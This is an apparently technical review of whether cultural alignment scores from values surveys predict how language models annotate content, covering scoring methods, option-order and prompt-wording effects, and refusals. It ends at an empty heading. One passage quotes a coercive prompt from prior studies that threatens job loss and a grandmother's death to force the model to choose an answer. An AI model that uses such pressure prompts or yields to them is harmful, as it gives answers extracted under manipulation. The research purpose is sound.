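# Whether survey-based cultural alignment scores predict how language models label, rank and judge

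## What a survey-based cultural alignment score is and what it is asked to predict

A survey-based cultural alignment score measures how closely a language model's answers to a values questionnaire match those of a country's human respondents. Researchers devised such scores to find out whose opinions a model's output resembles, but the scores also seem useful for choosing a model. Suppose a company runs a discussion forum in Egypt and wants a model to flag posts that its Egyptian users would consider hate speech. It has several models to choose from but no labels from Egyptians to test them on, so it picks the model whose survey answers best match those of Egyptian respondents.

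That choice rests on several assumptions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) names three behind survey-based evaluations in general: stability (the agreement belongs to the model and is not a by-product of the test's design), extrapolability (agreement with a culture on a few issues carries over to other issues) and steerability (a prompt can reliably make the model represent a given culture). The company must also assume that agreement carries over to a different kind of task, which goes beyond extrapolability in Khan's sense. For example, the model might rate how justifiable abortion is on a ten-point scale in the survey, but have to decide whether a joke about a religious minority is hate on the forum. The company must further assume that Egyptians' survey values are related to how Egyptians label posts, and that the gap between the best model and the runner-up is larger than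 the noise in the scores.

### The questionnaires

Most of the material comes from three survey instruments. All three use a closed format, meaning the respondent must choose one of the listed options.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has covered people's values and beliefs in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The seventh wave has 259 questions and shares a common core with a sister survey, the European Values Study. The two surveys' joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave of the WVS began in 2024 and should run through 2026. Papers that use the seventh wave therefore compare current models with answers people gave some years ago.

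Few papers use the whole questionnaire. A popular alternative is the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries on two axes using ten survey items: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, and two short indices of post-materialist priorities and autonomy. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. In the World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis represents how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the second how freely people plan their lives without regard to obligations to kin.

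The axes come from a principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of items along which respondents differ most. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from almost 400,000 individual responses and found that the two axes capture 39% of the variation. The map therefore leaves out most of the differences between respondents, even on these ten items. None of the ten items covers insults, hatred or the limits of acceptable speech.

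Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM) has 24 questions with five answer options each. Researchers convert the answers into scores on six dimensions of national culture, including power distance (how far people accept unequal power) and individualism. Ten of the questions in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) concern an ideal job, for instance how important it is to have a boss one can respect. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module* page restricts the instrument to comparisons between samples that match in everything but culture, and rules out using it on individuals or on a single group. A language model has no age, schooling or occupation to match on, so scoring one with the VSM is an improvised use of the questions, even if its scores agree with a country's.

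*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with the answer distributions of many countries. Durmus and colleagues built it at the AI company Anthropic from 2,203 questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the WVS. The questions lean towards public affairs, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Durmus and colleagues warned that these surveys were not designed for language models, and that their construct validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to measure) is limited when they are applied to models.

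### Putting the questions to a model

The simplest procedure is to paste the survey question into a prompt. Tao and colleagues began their prompt with a sentence that names no nationality: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then gave the question and its answer scale, and told the model to reply with a number and no reasons. For every model except the oldest, they repeated this with ten versions of the first sentence, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen", and averaged the results.

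Cultural prompting means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or group. Tao and colleagues change only the opening of the prompt, replacing the average human being with, for example, someone born and living in Thailand. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave much fuller descriptions. They paired each of 303 Egyptian respondents to the WVS with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They then had the model answer 30 questions as each person, using a description that also gave the person's region.

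A score measured without cultural prompting describes the model's default answers, while a score measured with it describes how well the model imitates people from the country when asked. The two can differ a lot. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the figure rose to 73.9%, far above the roughly 31% of actual Russian respondents who chose that option. The forum would have to decide whether its labelling prompt will mention Egypt, and then look at the score measured with the same kind of prompt.

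Researchers also disagree about what counts as the model's answer. Tao and colleagues used the single number the model printed. Durmus and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each option. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, had each model write out a percentage for every option. Instead of using a questionnaire format, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked a model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and report the responses. A second model then sorted those responses into for and against. They used the language of the prompt (Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese) to represent a country instead of naming one.

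### From answers to a score

Take one item on a scale from 1 to 10. The country's answer is 2 and the model's is 4.

Exact match gives 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other, so this item scores 0. Partial credit takes the order of the options into account:

1 − |model − survey| / (options − 1)

Partial credit here is 1 − 2/9 = 0.78. If the model had answered 10, exact match would still be 0, but partial credit would fall to 1 − 8/9 = 0.11. The overall score is the average across items, and also across people when the model is compared with individual respondents.

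AlKhamissi and colleagues reported both exact match (Hard) and partial credit (Soft), and the choice between them matters for the forum. On the Egyptian survey, averaged over English and Arabic prompts, GPT-3.5 had the best partial-credit score of four models (48.6 out of 100), followed by AceGPT-Chat (47.8), which its developers had adapted to Arabic. By exact match, AceGPT-Chat came first with 29.7 and GPT-3.5 third with 26.0. A company choosing a model for Egypt from these scores would therefore have picked GPT-3.5 by partial credit and AceGPT-Chat by exact match. These are old models, and the scores are low partly because the researchers dropped every case in which the paired Egyptian and American had given the same answer.

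A country does not really have one answer, of course. Its respondents spread over the options, and Durmus and colleagues compared the whole spread with the model's. For a model m, a country c and n questions, their score is

S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − JSD(model's distribution, country's distribution)]

where the sum runs over the questions and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two. With logarithms to base 2 it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If 60% of respondents agree with a statement and 40% disagree, a model that splits its probability the same way scores 1. A model that puts everything on "agree" scores about 0.51, although it has picked the majority's answer and would get full marks on an exact match with it.

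The Jensen-Shannon distance does not depend on the order of the options. If every respondent chose 2 and the model always chose 4, the similarity would be 0, the same as if the model always chose 10. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to be moved and over how many steps. When the respondents and the model each put all their weight on a single option, this score reduces to partial credit, and the worked item again scores 0.78.

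Distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map needs all ten items at once. Tao and colleagues standardised the model's answers with the means and spreads of the human data, applied the weights from the human principal component analysis, and rescaled the result to the map's published units. That gives the model a position (x, y), and the score is the straight-line distance to the country's position:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

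A smaller distance means better alignment. You cannot recover the individual answers from the distance, because two quite different sets of ten answers can map to the same point.

### The finding that made the scores popular

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. Without cultural prompting, all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, on the self-expression side of the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

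Cultural prompting cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71% of the countries. It worked especially well for Jordan, where the distance fell to 0.36. But it moved the model much further from Finnish respondents, raising the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

OpenAI has since replaced these models, but later work has found the same Western lean. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models, including several Chinese ones. Ten answered enough items to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, though the paper's noise estimates leave their individual positions much less certain.

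### Annotation behaviour

The forum's company is instead buying annotation behaviour, which is how a model labels, rates, ranks or judges items when it does the work of a human annotator. A labelling model might sort posts into hate and not hate. A ranking model puts items in order, such as job applications or search results. A judging model picks the better of two answers to the same request, or grades each one.

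Annotation alignment is how closely a model's output matches the annotations that people from a particular country gave the same items. For labels, researchers usually have several people from the country label each item, then count how often the model's label matches the majority label. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) did this for each country, prompting models to choose between "hate" and "not hate", and found that GPT models' labels best matched those from the core English-speaking countries. For ratings, researchers can use the average gap or the correlation between the model's ratings and the annotators'. For rankings or pairwise judgements, they can use the share of pairs that the model and the annotators put in the same order.

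Such figures need careful reading because countries differ in how often their annotators apply a label. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), people in five countries labelled the same items, and Chinese annotators called about 63% of them hate speech, compared with about 51% for US annotators. A program that labelled every item hate speech would therefore agree with about 63% of the Chinese labels and 51% of the US ones, and would look better suited to China.

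Annotators within a country also disagree fairly often. In the study, their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, ranged from 0.39 in Mexico to 0.47 in the United States. No model can match all of a country's annotators when they disagree this often.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A measurement is reliable if it stays consistent when someone repeats it or changes irrelevant details. If changing "average person" to "typical person" in the prompt lowers a model's score for Egypt from 0.80 to 0.65, the score is unreliable. Rystrøm and colleagues checked reliability by raising the same topics repeatedly and correlating the stances in the models' responses. For human survey data, repeated resampling gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. Correlations for the models, Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's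 models up to GPT-4o, were lower in every language.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separately measured behaviour. Some papers use the related term ecological validity, usually for how closely a test resembles real use. To check the predictive validity of the Egyptian score, one would compute it for several models, have the same models label posts that Egyptians had also labelled, and see whether higher-scoring models agreed more with the Egyptian labels. The second measurement has to be separate from the survey, because good results on 30 WVS questions and then on 30 more would show only that a model answers WVS questions well.

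An unreliable score cannot predict much, because part of it changes from one run to the next. But reliability is not enough for prediction. For example, a model that answers 4 to every item every time is perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad make the same point about their own noise test, which a model could pass on every item even if its answers had no meaningful relation to what the questions measure in people.

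Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to surveys such as the WVS correlate with their real-world behaviour. This probably explains why researchers adopted these surveys for language models. But Tao and colleagues also say that one cannot assume the same correlation for a model's answers, because people and models may arrive at an answer in very different ways.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) makes the more basic objection that comparing models with survey statistics is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment, whatever the results. That may be right, but it would not settle the forum's problem. A postcode predicts income without measuring it, and a survey score could in principle sort models correctly by how they label even if it is a poor measure of culture.

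### Three predictions that people run together

Alignment scores can be arranged in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each country. A reader can compare the scores in one column to ask which model suits Egypt, or the scores in one row to ask which country a model suits. The grid can't show which posts a model will label differently from Egyptians, because each score is an average over items.

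Tao and colleagues find that each model is nearer to Finland or the Netherlands than to Jordan, which does not show which model to use in Jordan. Liu and colleagues report comparisons across countries and across models separately, using 144 WVS questions in 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, agreed most with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and least with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). The forum could still be right to choose DeepSeek-R1 if its competitors did worse on Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average over all countries (0.862), but that does not show which model agreed most with Egypt.

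Small differences also decide how models rank within a column. For China, with English prompts and no cultural prompting, the eight models that Liu and colleagues list scored between 0.782 and 0.835, with Qwen2.5 second and DeepSeek-V3 seventh. When the researchers told the models to answer as Chinese people and wrote the prompts in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 rose to third and Qwen2.5 fell to fifth. GPT-5 came first both times, but anyone choosing among the other models would first need to know which prompting method resembles the labelling job.

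Predictions about particular items are the most demanding and often the most useful. Two models might each agree with Egyptian annotators on 80 posts out of 100, one with its errors scattered across topics and the other with all twenty on posts about religion. The forum would want to know about this difference before it let either model remove posts. A survey could help only if a model's answers on a topic predicted its errors on posts about that topic. In this case, the model whose answers about God and religious authority differ greatly from Egyptians' would have to be the one that mislabels posts about religion.

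## Experiments that change option order, wording and tone

A model's answers about God can predict how it labels posts about religion only if those answers stay consistent. Several research groups have therefore varied how a question is presented while keeping its meaning the same.

### Reversing the options

Khan, with Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, selected 180 four-point-scale questions from GlobalOpinionQA with complete data for 15 countries. They tested five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Each model answered each question three times at temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer.

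The researchers asked the models how important religion is in their lives, listing the options either from "very important" (1) to "not at all important" (4) or the other way round. They also varied whether the models had to reply with the option's number or its full text. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so that one step on the four-point scale is 0.33, and compared each model's average answer between formats.

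Every model's answers changed significantly, and the shift in the average often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step, but the countries' averages are also close together. Suppose Jordanians average 0.40 on a set of questions and Brazilians 0.52. A model that averages 0.43 with one order and 0.55 with the other resembles Jordan in the first run and Brazil in the second. The shift should be compared with the spread between countries because a survey meant to show which country a model resembles has to distinguish gaps of this size.

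It is less suited to the forum's problem of choosing among models for one country, because a shift that affected all models alike might leave that choice unchanged. Khan and colleagues also measured changes in the answers, and an alignment score may not change by the same amount. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked such a score directly, using 134 four-option questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion-poll questions. For the model Gemma 12B, the Wasserstein distance to the human answers varied only between 0.267 and 0.285 across option orders. An average distance can stay nearly the same while individual answers change, because some move closer to the respondents' answers and others move further away.

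### Position bias and label bias

Reversing the scale in the MIT experiment moved "Very important" from the top of the list to the bottom and changed its number from 1 to 4. Either change could affect the answer. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of the letter or number attached to it.

Both can arise because a model replies by assigning probabilities to possible next words or symbols. When the reply must be a single label, "1" and "4" compete directly, and the content of the options is only one influence on their probabilities. Suppose the content alone would make "agree" 60% likely and "disagree" 40%, and that listing an option first moderately raises that option's probability. "Agree" might then get 73% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so at temperature 0 the printed answer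 would switch from "agree" to "disagree". If the content alone made "agree" 95% likely, the same order effect would give it 97% when first and 91% when second, and the printed answer would not change. Order effects should therefore be largest on questions where the model has no strong leaning.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that separate the two biases. When Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed the option labels from exam questions, GPT-3.5's imbalance between options fell from 5.5 to 1.0 on their measure, which suggests that the labels were the main cause. On 1,000 balanced questions, an early Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often.

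The direction of position bias also varies. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on World Values Survey questions, with ten kinds of changes to the wording and answer options. All nine favoured the last option to varying degrees, and larger models were generally more robust. *SCOPE* (2025) found that on four-option questions, ChatGPT and Llama models mostly chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. Researchers therefore cannot apply the same correction to every model's score.

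Newer models may be steadier, at least on some tasks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models give in to their users, sampled 33 answers per question from each model, 12 of them with the options flipped. All 33 answers were the same in 82.7% of question-model pairs. GPT-5-mini was an exception in the study's follow-up questions. Its answers shifted by 23.3 percentage points towards the last option in a yes/no format, and by 15.8 points towards the first when it restated its view openly. The study did not use values questionnaires, so its results give only a rough idea of how current models would behave on one.

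### Changing the instructions

Nguyen and Ahmad varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the question, and kept the answer options the same. They put the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map to twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They collected the main answers in May and July 2026, when most of the models were already old.

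Their 30 prompts combined ten descriptions of the respondent, like those Tao and colleagues used, with three tones. The standard prompts only introduced a survey question, the friendly ones invited the respondent to share honest thoughts, and the combative ones demanded a direct and decisive answer. The researchers also ran one prompt with ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random draws a model makes when it picks among probable words, so comparing answers across seeds shows how much they vary by chance.

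They combined the results in a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first covers the model's answers across seeds, the second its answers across the 30 prompts, and the third the different models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

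When GPT-4o rated how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10, its answers had a standard deviation of 1.03 across seeds and 0.98 across prompts. The sum of these is 1.38 times the standard deviation of the models' averages, which was 1.46, so a single run could not reliably tell GPT-4o apart from the average model on this question.

The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, or 42%, and exceeded 2 in 14. It exceeded 1 on nine of ten questions for Yi-6B, six for GPT-4o, two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B's answers hardly varied, but they placed it far above most of the other models on the map, beyond the top edge of the printed chart.

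Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from the countries in the study by Tao and colleagues (2.42). A change of tone could therefore decide which countries a model appears to resemble. Mistral-7B moved the most, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values.

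Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, rated the justifiability of homosexuality differently under 25 of the 29 other prompts than under the first. This count makes the answers look less stable than they were. If the first prompt drew an unusual answer, most of the others would differ from it even if they largely agreed among themselves. The standard deviation across all the prompts was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, and the noise-to-signal ratio was 0.57, well below 1. The change would affect an exact-match score a great deal, and a score that gives partial credit much less.

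*The Generation Gap* (2024) found a similar pattern using eight prompts on 249 World Values Survey questions. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but for 95.5% of them more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours. Under partial credit, moving to a neighbouring option changes an item's score by 0.11 on a ten-point scale and by 0.33 on a four-point scale.

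### Does the noise-to-signal ratio measure the right thing?

The "cultural signal" in the formula is the spread between models, not between countries. If twelve models gave nearly the same answer about God, σ_culture would be tiny, and even slight noise would raise the ratio above 1. That noise might still be negligible compared with the difference between Egypt and Sweden. Adding one model with very different answers would increase σ_culture and make every other model look more reliable, even though their answers hadn't changed.

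So the 42% figure does not measure how often noise outweighs the differences between countries, which is the comparison Khan and colleagues made. The spread between models is closer to what the forum needs, though, because the company wants to tell models apart. The name is still misleading, because models can differ for many reasons and the formula counts every difference as culture.

The numerator is also too large if the two sources of noise are independent. In that case chance variation from the seed and from the prompt will partly cancel out, and the combined standard deviation is found in quadrature:

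σ_noise = √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²)

For GPT-4o on abortion, this gives √(1.03² + 0.98²) = 1.42, and the ratio falls from 1.38 to 0.97. Applying the same calculation to the paper's full table leaves about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) above 1, down from 42%. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that the simple sum is an upper bound on the noise and call it conservative. It is conservative for certifying that an answer is stable, but it tends to overcount unstable answers.

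The seed and prompt figures are also not fully compatible. For the small open-weight models, the researchers measured seed noise at temperature 1 but prompt noise at temperature 0, so a survey run entirely at temperature 0 would have less noise than the formula implies. They queried the two GPT-4o models with ordinary random sampling throughout, so those models' prompt figures already include some of the seed noise. Claude's interface offered no seed setting, so the researchers entered its seed noise as zero, and its true ratios could be higher.

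The least stable models remain unstable after the correction. Yi-6B still has eight questions above 1. About a third of all pairs is also a lot for an instrument with only ten questions.

### Refusals and a reworded question about God

Nguyen and Ahmad excluded three of the 120 model-question pairs (twelve models, ten questions) because the models refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, the Arabic-adapted model, refused the one on national pride. Recording refusals as zero variation would have made a model that never answered count as perfectly reliable.

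Leaving refusals out creates a different problem, because models don't refuse questions at random. They refuse questions on contested subjects, which also separate countries most clearly on the map. Suppose a model averages 0.80 in partial credit on eight questions and refuses the other two. Its score over all ten could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84, depending on what it would have answered. Reporting 0.80 assumes that its answers to the two refused questions would have matched the country's respondents as well as its other eight did.

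Partial refusals are harder to spot. On the importance of God, AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer under only 4 of the 30 prompts. Those four answers were identical, so the table shows its prompt noise as zero, but its five usable answers across seeds had a standard deviation of 4.67 on the ten-point scale. A reader who saw only the prompt figure would think the model answers this question consistently.

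The forum might well have shortlisted AceGPT-7B, but the model has no position on the map because its answer on national pride is missing. Purely as an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in that answer with the middle of the scale. This put the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. We can't tell from the model's refusals whether it would label Arabic posts well.

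To get around a refusal by AceGPT-7B, the researchers first asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's wording, "How important is God in your life?" The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they returned to the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95 and the question about abortion became the noisiest.

They conclude that paraphrasing can move unreliability from one question to another. The evidence is thin, since the abortion question may have become the most unreliable only because the question about God no longer was. The result does show that changing a few words can determine whether a question passes the test. It also shows a trade-off in surveying models, because a rewording that gets more answers may no longer match the question the human respondents answered.

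### A contrary result from Hofstede's questionnaire

Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, reported more reassuring results on consistency within one language. They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to six chat models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Mixtral families, all now long out of date. Each model answered as 54 invented people of different nationalities, ages and sexes, ten times per question. In one condition, the researchers shuffled the order of the options but kept each option's original number with its text.

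For each model, they averaged the answers to each question, then correlated the 24 averages from before shuffling with the 24 from after. The correlations ranged from 0.718 to 0.938. The scores on Hofstede's dimensions changed much more, as the figures for individualism show.

| Model | Correlation across the 24 questions | Individualism, original order | Individualism, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
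| Llama2-7b | 0.894 | 20 | 8 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.861 | 45 | 29 |
| Llama2-70b | 0.938 | 67 | 28 |
| Qwen-14b | 0.718 | 83 | 7 |
| Qwen-72b | 0.922 | 74 | 47 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.876 | 70 | 30 |

Qwen-14b fell by 76 points. The gap between the United States and China in the human data is 71.

The two sets of numbers are compatible because a correlation ignores the overall level and spread of the answers. If a model answers three questions with 1, 3 and 5, and then with 2, 3 and 4 after shuffling, the correlation is 1, but the difference between the first answer and the last has halved. Hofstede's dimensions are calculated from such differences. The formula for individualism subtracts the answer on personal time from the one on job security, and the answer on interesting work from the one on having a respected job, then multiplies both results by 35. A change of about half a point in each of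 the four answers is therefore enough to produce Qwen-14b's drop of 76 points.

Shuffling the answer options lowered the individualism score in all six models and moved most of the other dimension scores closer to zero. One likely reason is that a model that chooses partly by position drifts towards the middle of the scale when the options are shuffled. The differences between questions then all shrink, but their ranking by score stays largely the same.

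This also explains why Zhong and colleagues found a consistent pattern where Khan and colleagues found instability. Khan's group looked at the level of the answers and used a stronger treatment that changed the numbers as well as the order.

### When a stable ranking would be enough

If the forum only wants to pick the best model, the scores can be inexact as long as the models keep their order. High correlations across questions do not guarantee this. In the table, Qwen-14b goes from the most individualist of the six models to the least, although its 24 answers still correlate at 0.718. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.09, but it rises to 0.90 when Qwen-14b is excluded.

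Didenko and colleagues tested rankings on a larger and more recent panel of twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 224 short scenarios on the themes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, each with two defensible choices. The model gave advice in some scenarios, and in others it acted for a user, chose on someone's behalf or judged another person's behaviour. The average share of secular or emancipative choices ranged from 0.573 when models acted as agents to 0.797 when they judged others. The models' rankings in these roles agreed more than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places, and one Russian model, T-lite, went from 19th to 4th.

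This is a demanding test because changing the role alters the task more than reordering the options does. But the options always appeared in the same order, and the secular or emancipative choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically. A model that favours second options would score high in every role, and this bias would keep its rank stable. The researchers mention a pilot that found no substantial order effects, but they did not keep its details.

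An alignment score measures a model's distance from a country, so a change in tone that shifts all models equally can still change which one matches that country best. Finland, for example, lies among the models on the map. Suppose model A is 1 unit to Finland's left and model B is 1.5 units to its right. If a new tone moves both models 1 unit to the left, A will be 2 units from Finland and B only 0.5, making B the better match. This could not happen with a country that lies to the left of both models before and after the move. Because the models cluster on the self-expression side, a common shift may be less likely to change the ranking for Egypt or Jordan than the ranking for Finland.

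A stable ranking by distance would therefore be enough for choosing among models, provided that it holds among the leading candidates as well as across the whole panel. A rule such as "use any model that scores above 0.80" would need the scores themselves to be stable.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask each question in several orders and average the answers. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once. Researchers who want to preserve the order of a rating scale can reverse it half of the time. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) did this after finding that reversing the scale moved the average answers of systems built on the small model Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

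Flipping the option order leaves the middle option of a five-point scale in the middle, so it cannot remove a preference for central positions. *SCOPE* found relatively high rates of middle choices in Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five-option questions. Label bias also remains unless the researcher changes the labels separately from the positions.

Repeating a question in the same form helps much less. At temperature 0, the typical model in the study by Didenko and colleagues gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time, so thirty runs per scenario yielded hardly more information than one. Their review includes a comparison in which GPT-4 judged answers under a fixed budget. Its judgments agreed with people's 60.9% of the time with six repeats and 62.5% with three repeats in varied positions, a small gain for the same budget.

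Averaging over prompts works in a similar way. If the 30 prompts were independent samples of all the reasonable ways to word the instruction, averaging would shrink GPT-4o's prompt noise on the abortion question from 0.98 to 0.98/√30, or about 0.18. A careful average may therefore still be useful when the ratio for a single run is above 1. But averaging only reduces the effects of features that vary across the prompts. Tao and colleagues averaged ten descriptions of the respondent, all in the same neutral tone, so any shift caused by that tone would remain in their average.

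Reporting the spread lets the forum see whether one model consistently scores higher than another, though it doesn't make either score more precise. Suppose model A's score for Egypt ranges from 0.80 to 0.86 across 30 prompts and model B's from 0.78 to 0.84. Because the ranges overlap, the averages alone would be weak grounds for choosing A. But if A beat B under 27 of the 30 prompts, the ranking would be quite stable despite the overlap. Publishing the results for each prompt would allow this comparison.

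Changing the order of options can change individual answers while barely affecting the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options of a social-bias test, one of which was "unknown". Using a single fixed order misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of questions switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the options moved. Those switches matter more than the average for a forum that has to decide about particular posts.

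If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders of a yes/no question gives 50% for each answer, which removes the order effect but leaves no opinion to compare. The model will then look well aligned with any country whose respondents are evenly split. This problem could well affect older models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose work Didenko and colleagues review, found that models' survey answers tended towards uniform randomness after corrections for order and labels. Averaging over orders also still limits the model to the listed options.

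## Experiments that compare multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones

Open-ended questions have no list of options, and the answers look more like what chatbot users see. Several research groups have therefore put the same questions to models in both formats. If a model takes the same position in both, the questionnaire is a convenient substitute for open-ended questions, but otherwise someone has to decide which answer counts.

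### The Political Compass Test

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* The test is an online quiz that places people on a left-right economic axis and a libertarian-authoritarian social axis. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. In January 2024, the researchers tested ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all long since superseded.

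The researchers first listed the options without requiring the models to choose one. Three of the four GPT versions and Zephyr, a small open model, never picked an option, and the fourth GPT version picked one only once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for only 75.8% of the statements. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95% of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides. Only 6% were outright refusals.

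Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by instructing the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues found 12 papers that gave the test to language models, and ten of them did this. Röttger and colleagues then tried four such instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 versions gave almost no valid answers under any of them. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the Llama 2 models obeyed the plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

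Changing a single word in the prompt also changed the models' answers. The researchers tested the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, with ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt that asked for the model's "view", "perspective" or "thoughts". GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. Each model's two most distant positions on the compass were further apart than the quiz's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

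In the open-ended test, the same two models had to take a clear stance in texts for ten everyday settings, such as a post on a personal blog. GPT-4 then labelled each text "agree", "disagree" or "neither". In a sample of 200 texts, its labels matched human annotators' labels for 99% of the Mistral texts and all of the GPT-3.5 texts.

GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 statements under most of the multiple-choice prompts but disagreed with them under most of the open-ended ones. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Röttger and colleagues also report that the open-ended answers were generally more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions.

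The one-way switching suggests a simpler explanation than a change of politics. A model moves right on the compass when it stops agreeing with a left-wing statement, and becomes more libertarian when it stops agreeing with an authoritarian one. If most of the affected statements were left-wing or authoritarian, a general tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree in essays, would produce the same shift. The study can't separate these explanations. Its prompts also differed in pressure and genre, because the multiple-choice prompt included the threat about losing a job and the open-ended prompts asked for a blog post or an opinion piece.

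Free-text answers were sometimes inconsistent too. For 10 of the 62 statements, Mistral agreed in one writing task and disagreed in another, and GPT-3.5 did so for 13. These counts are lower than in multiple choice, which may be partly because a model that disagrees with nearly every statement will rarely contradict itself.

### Four formats for the same survey questions

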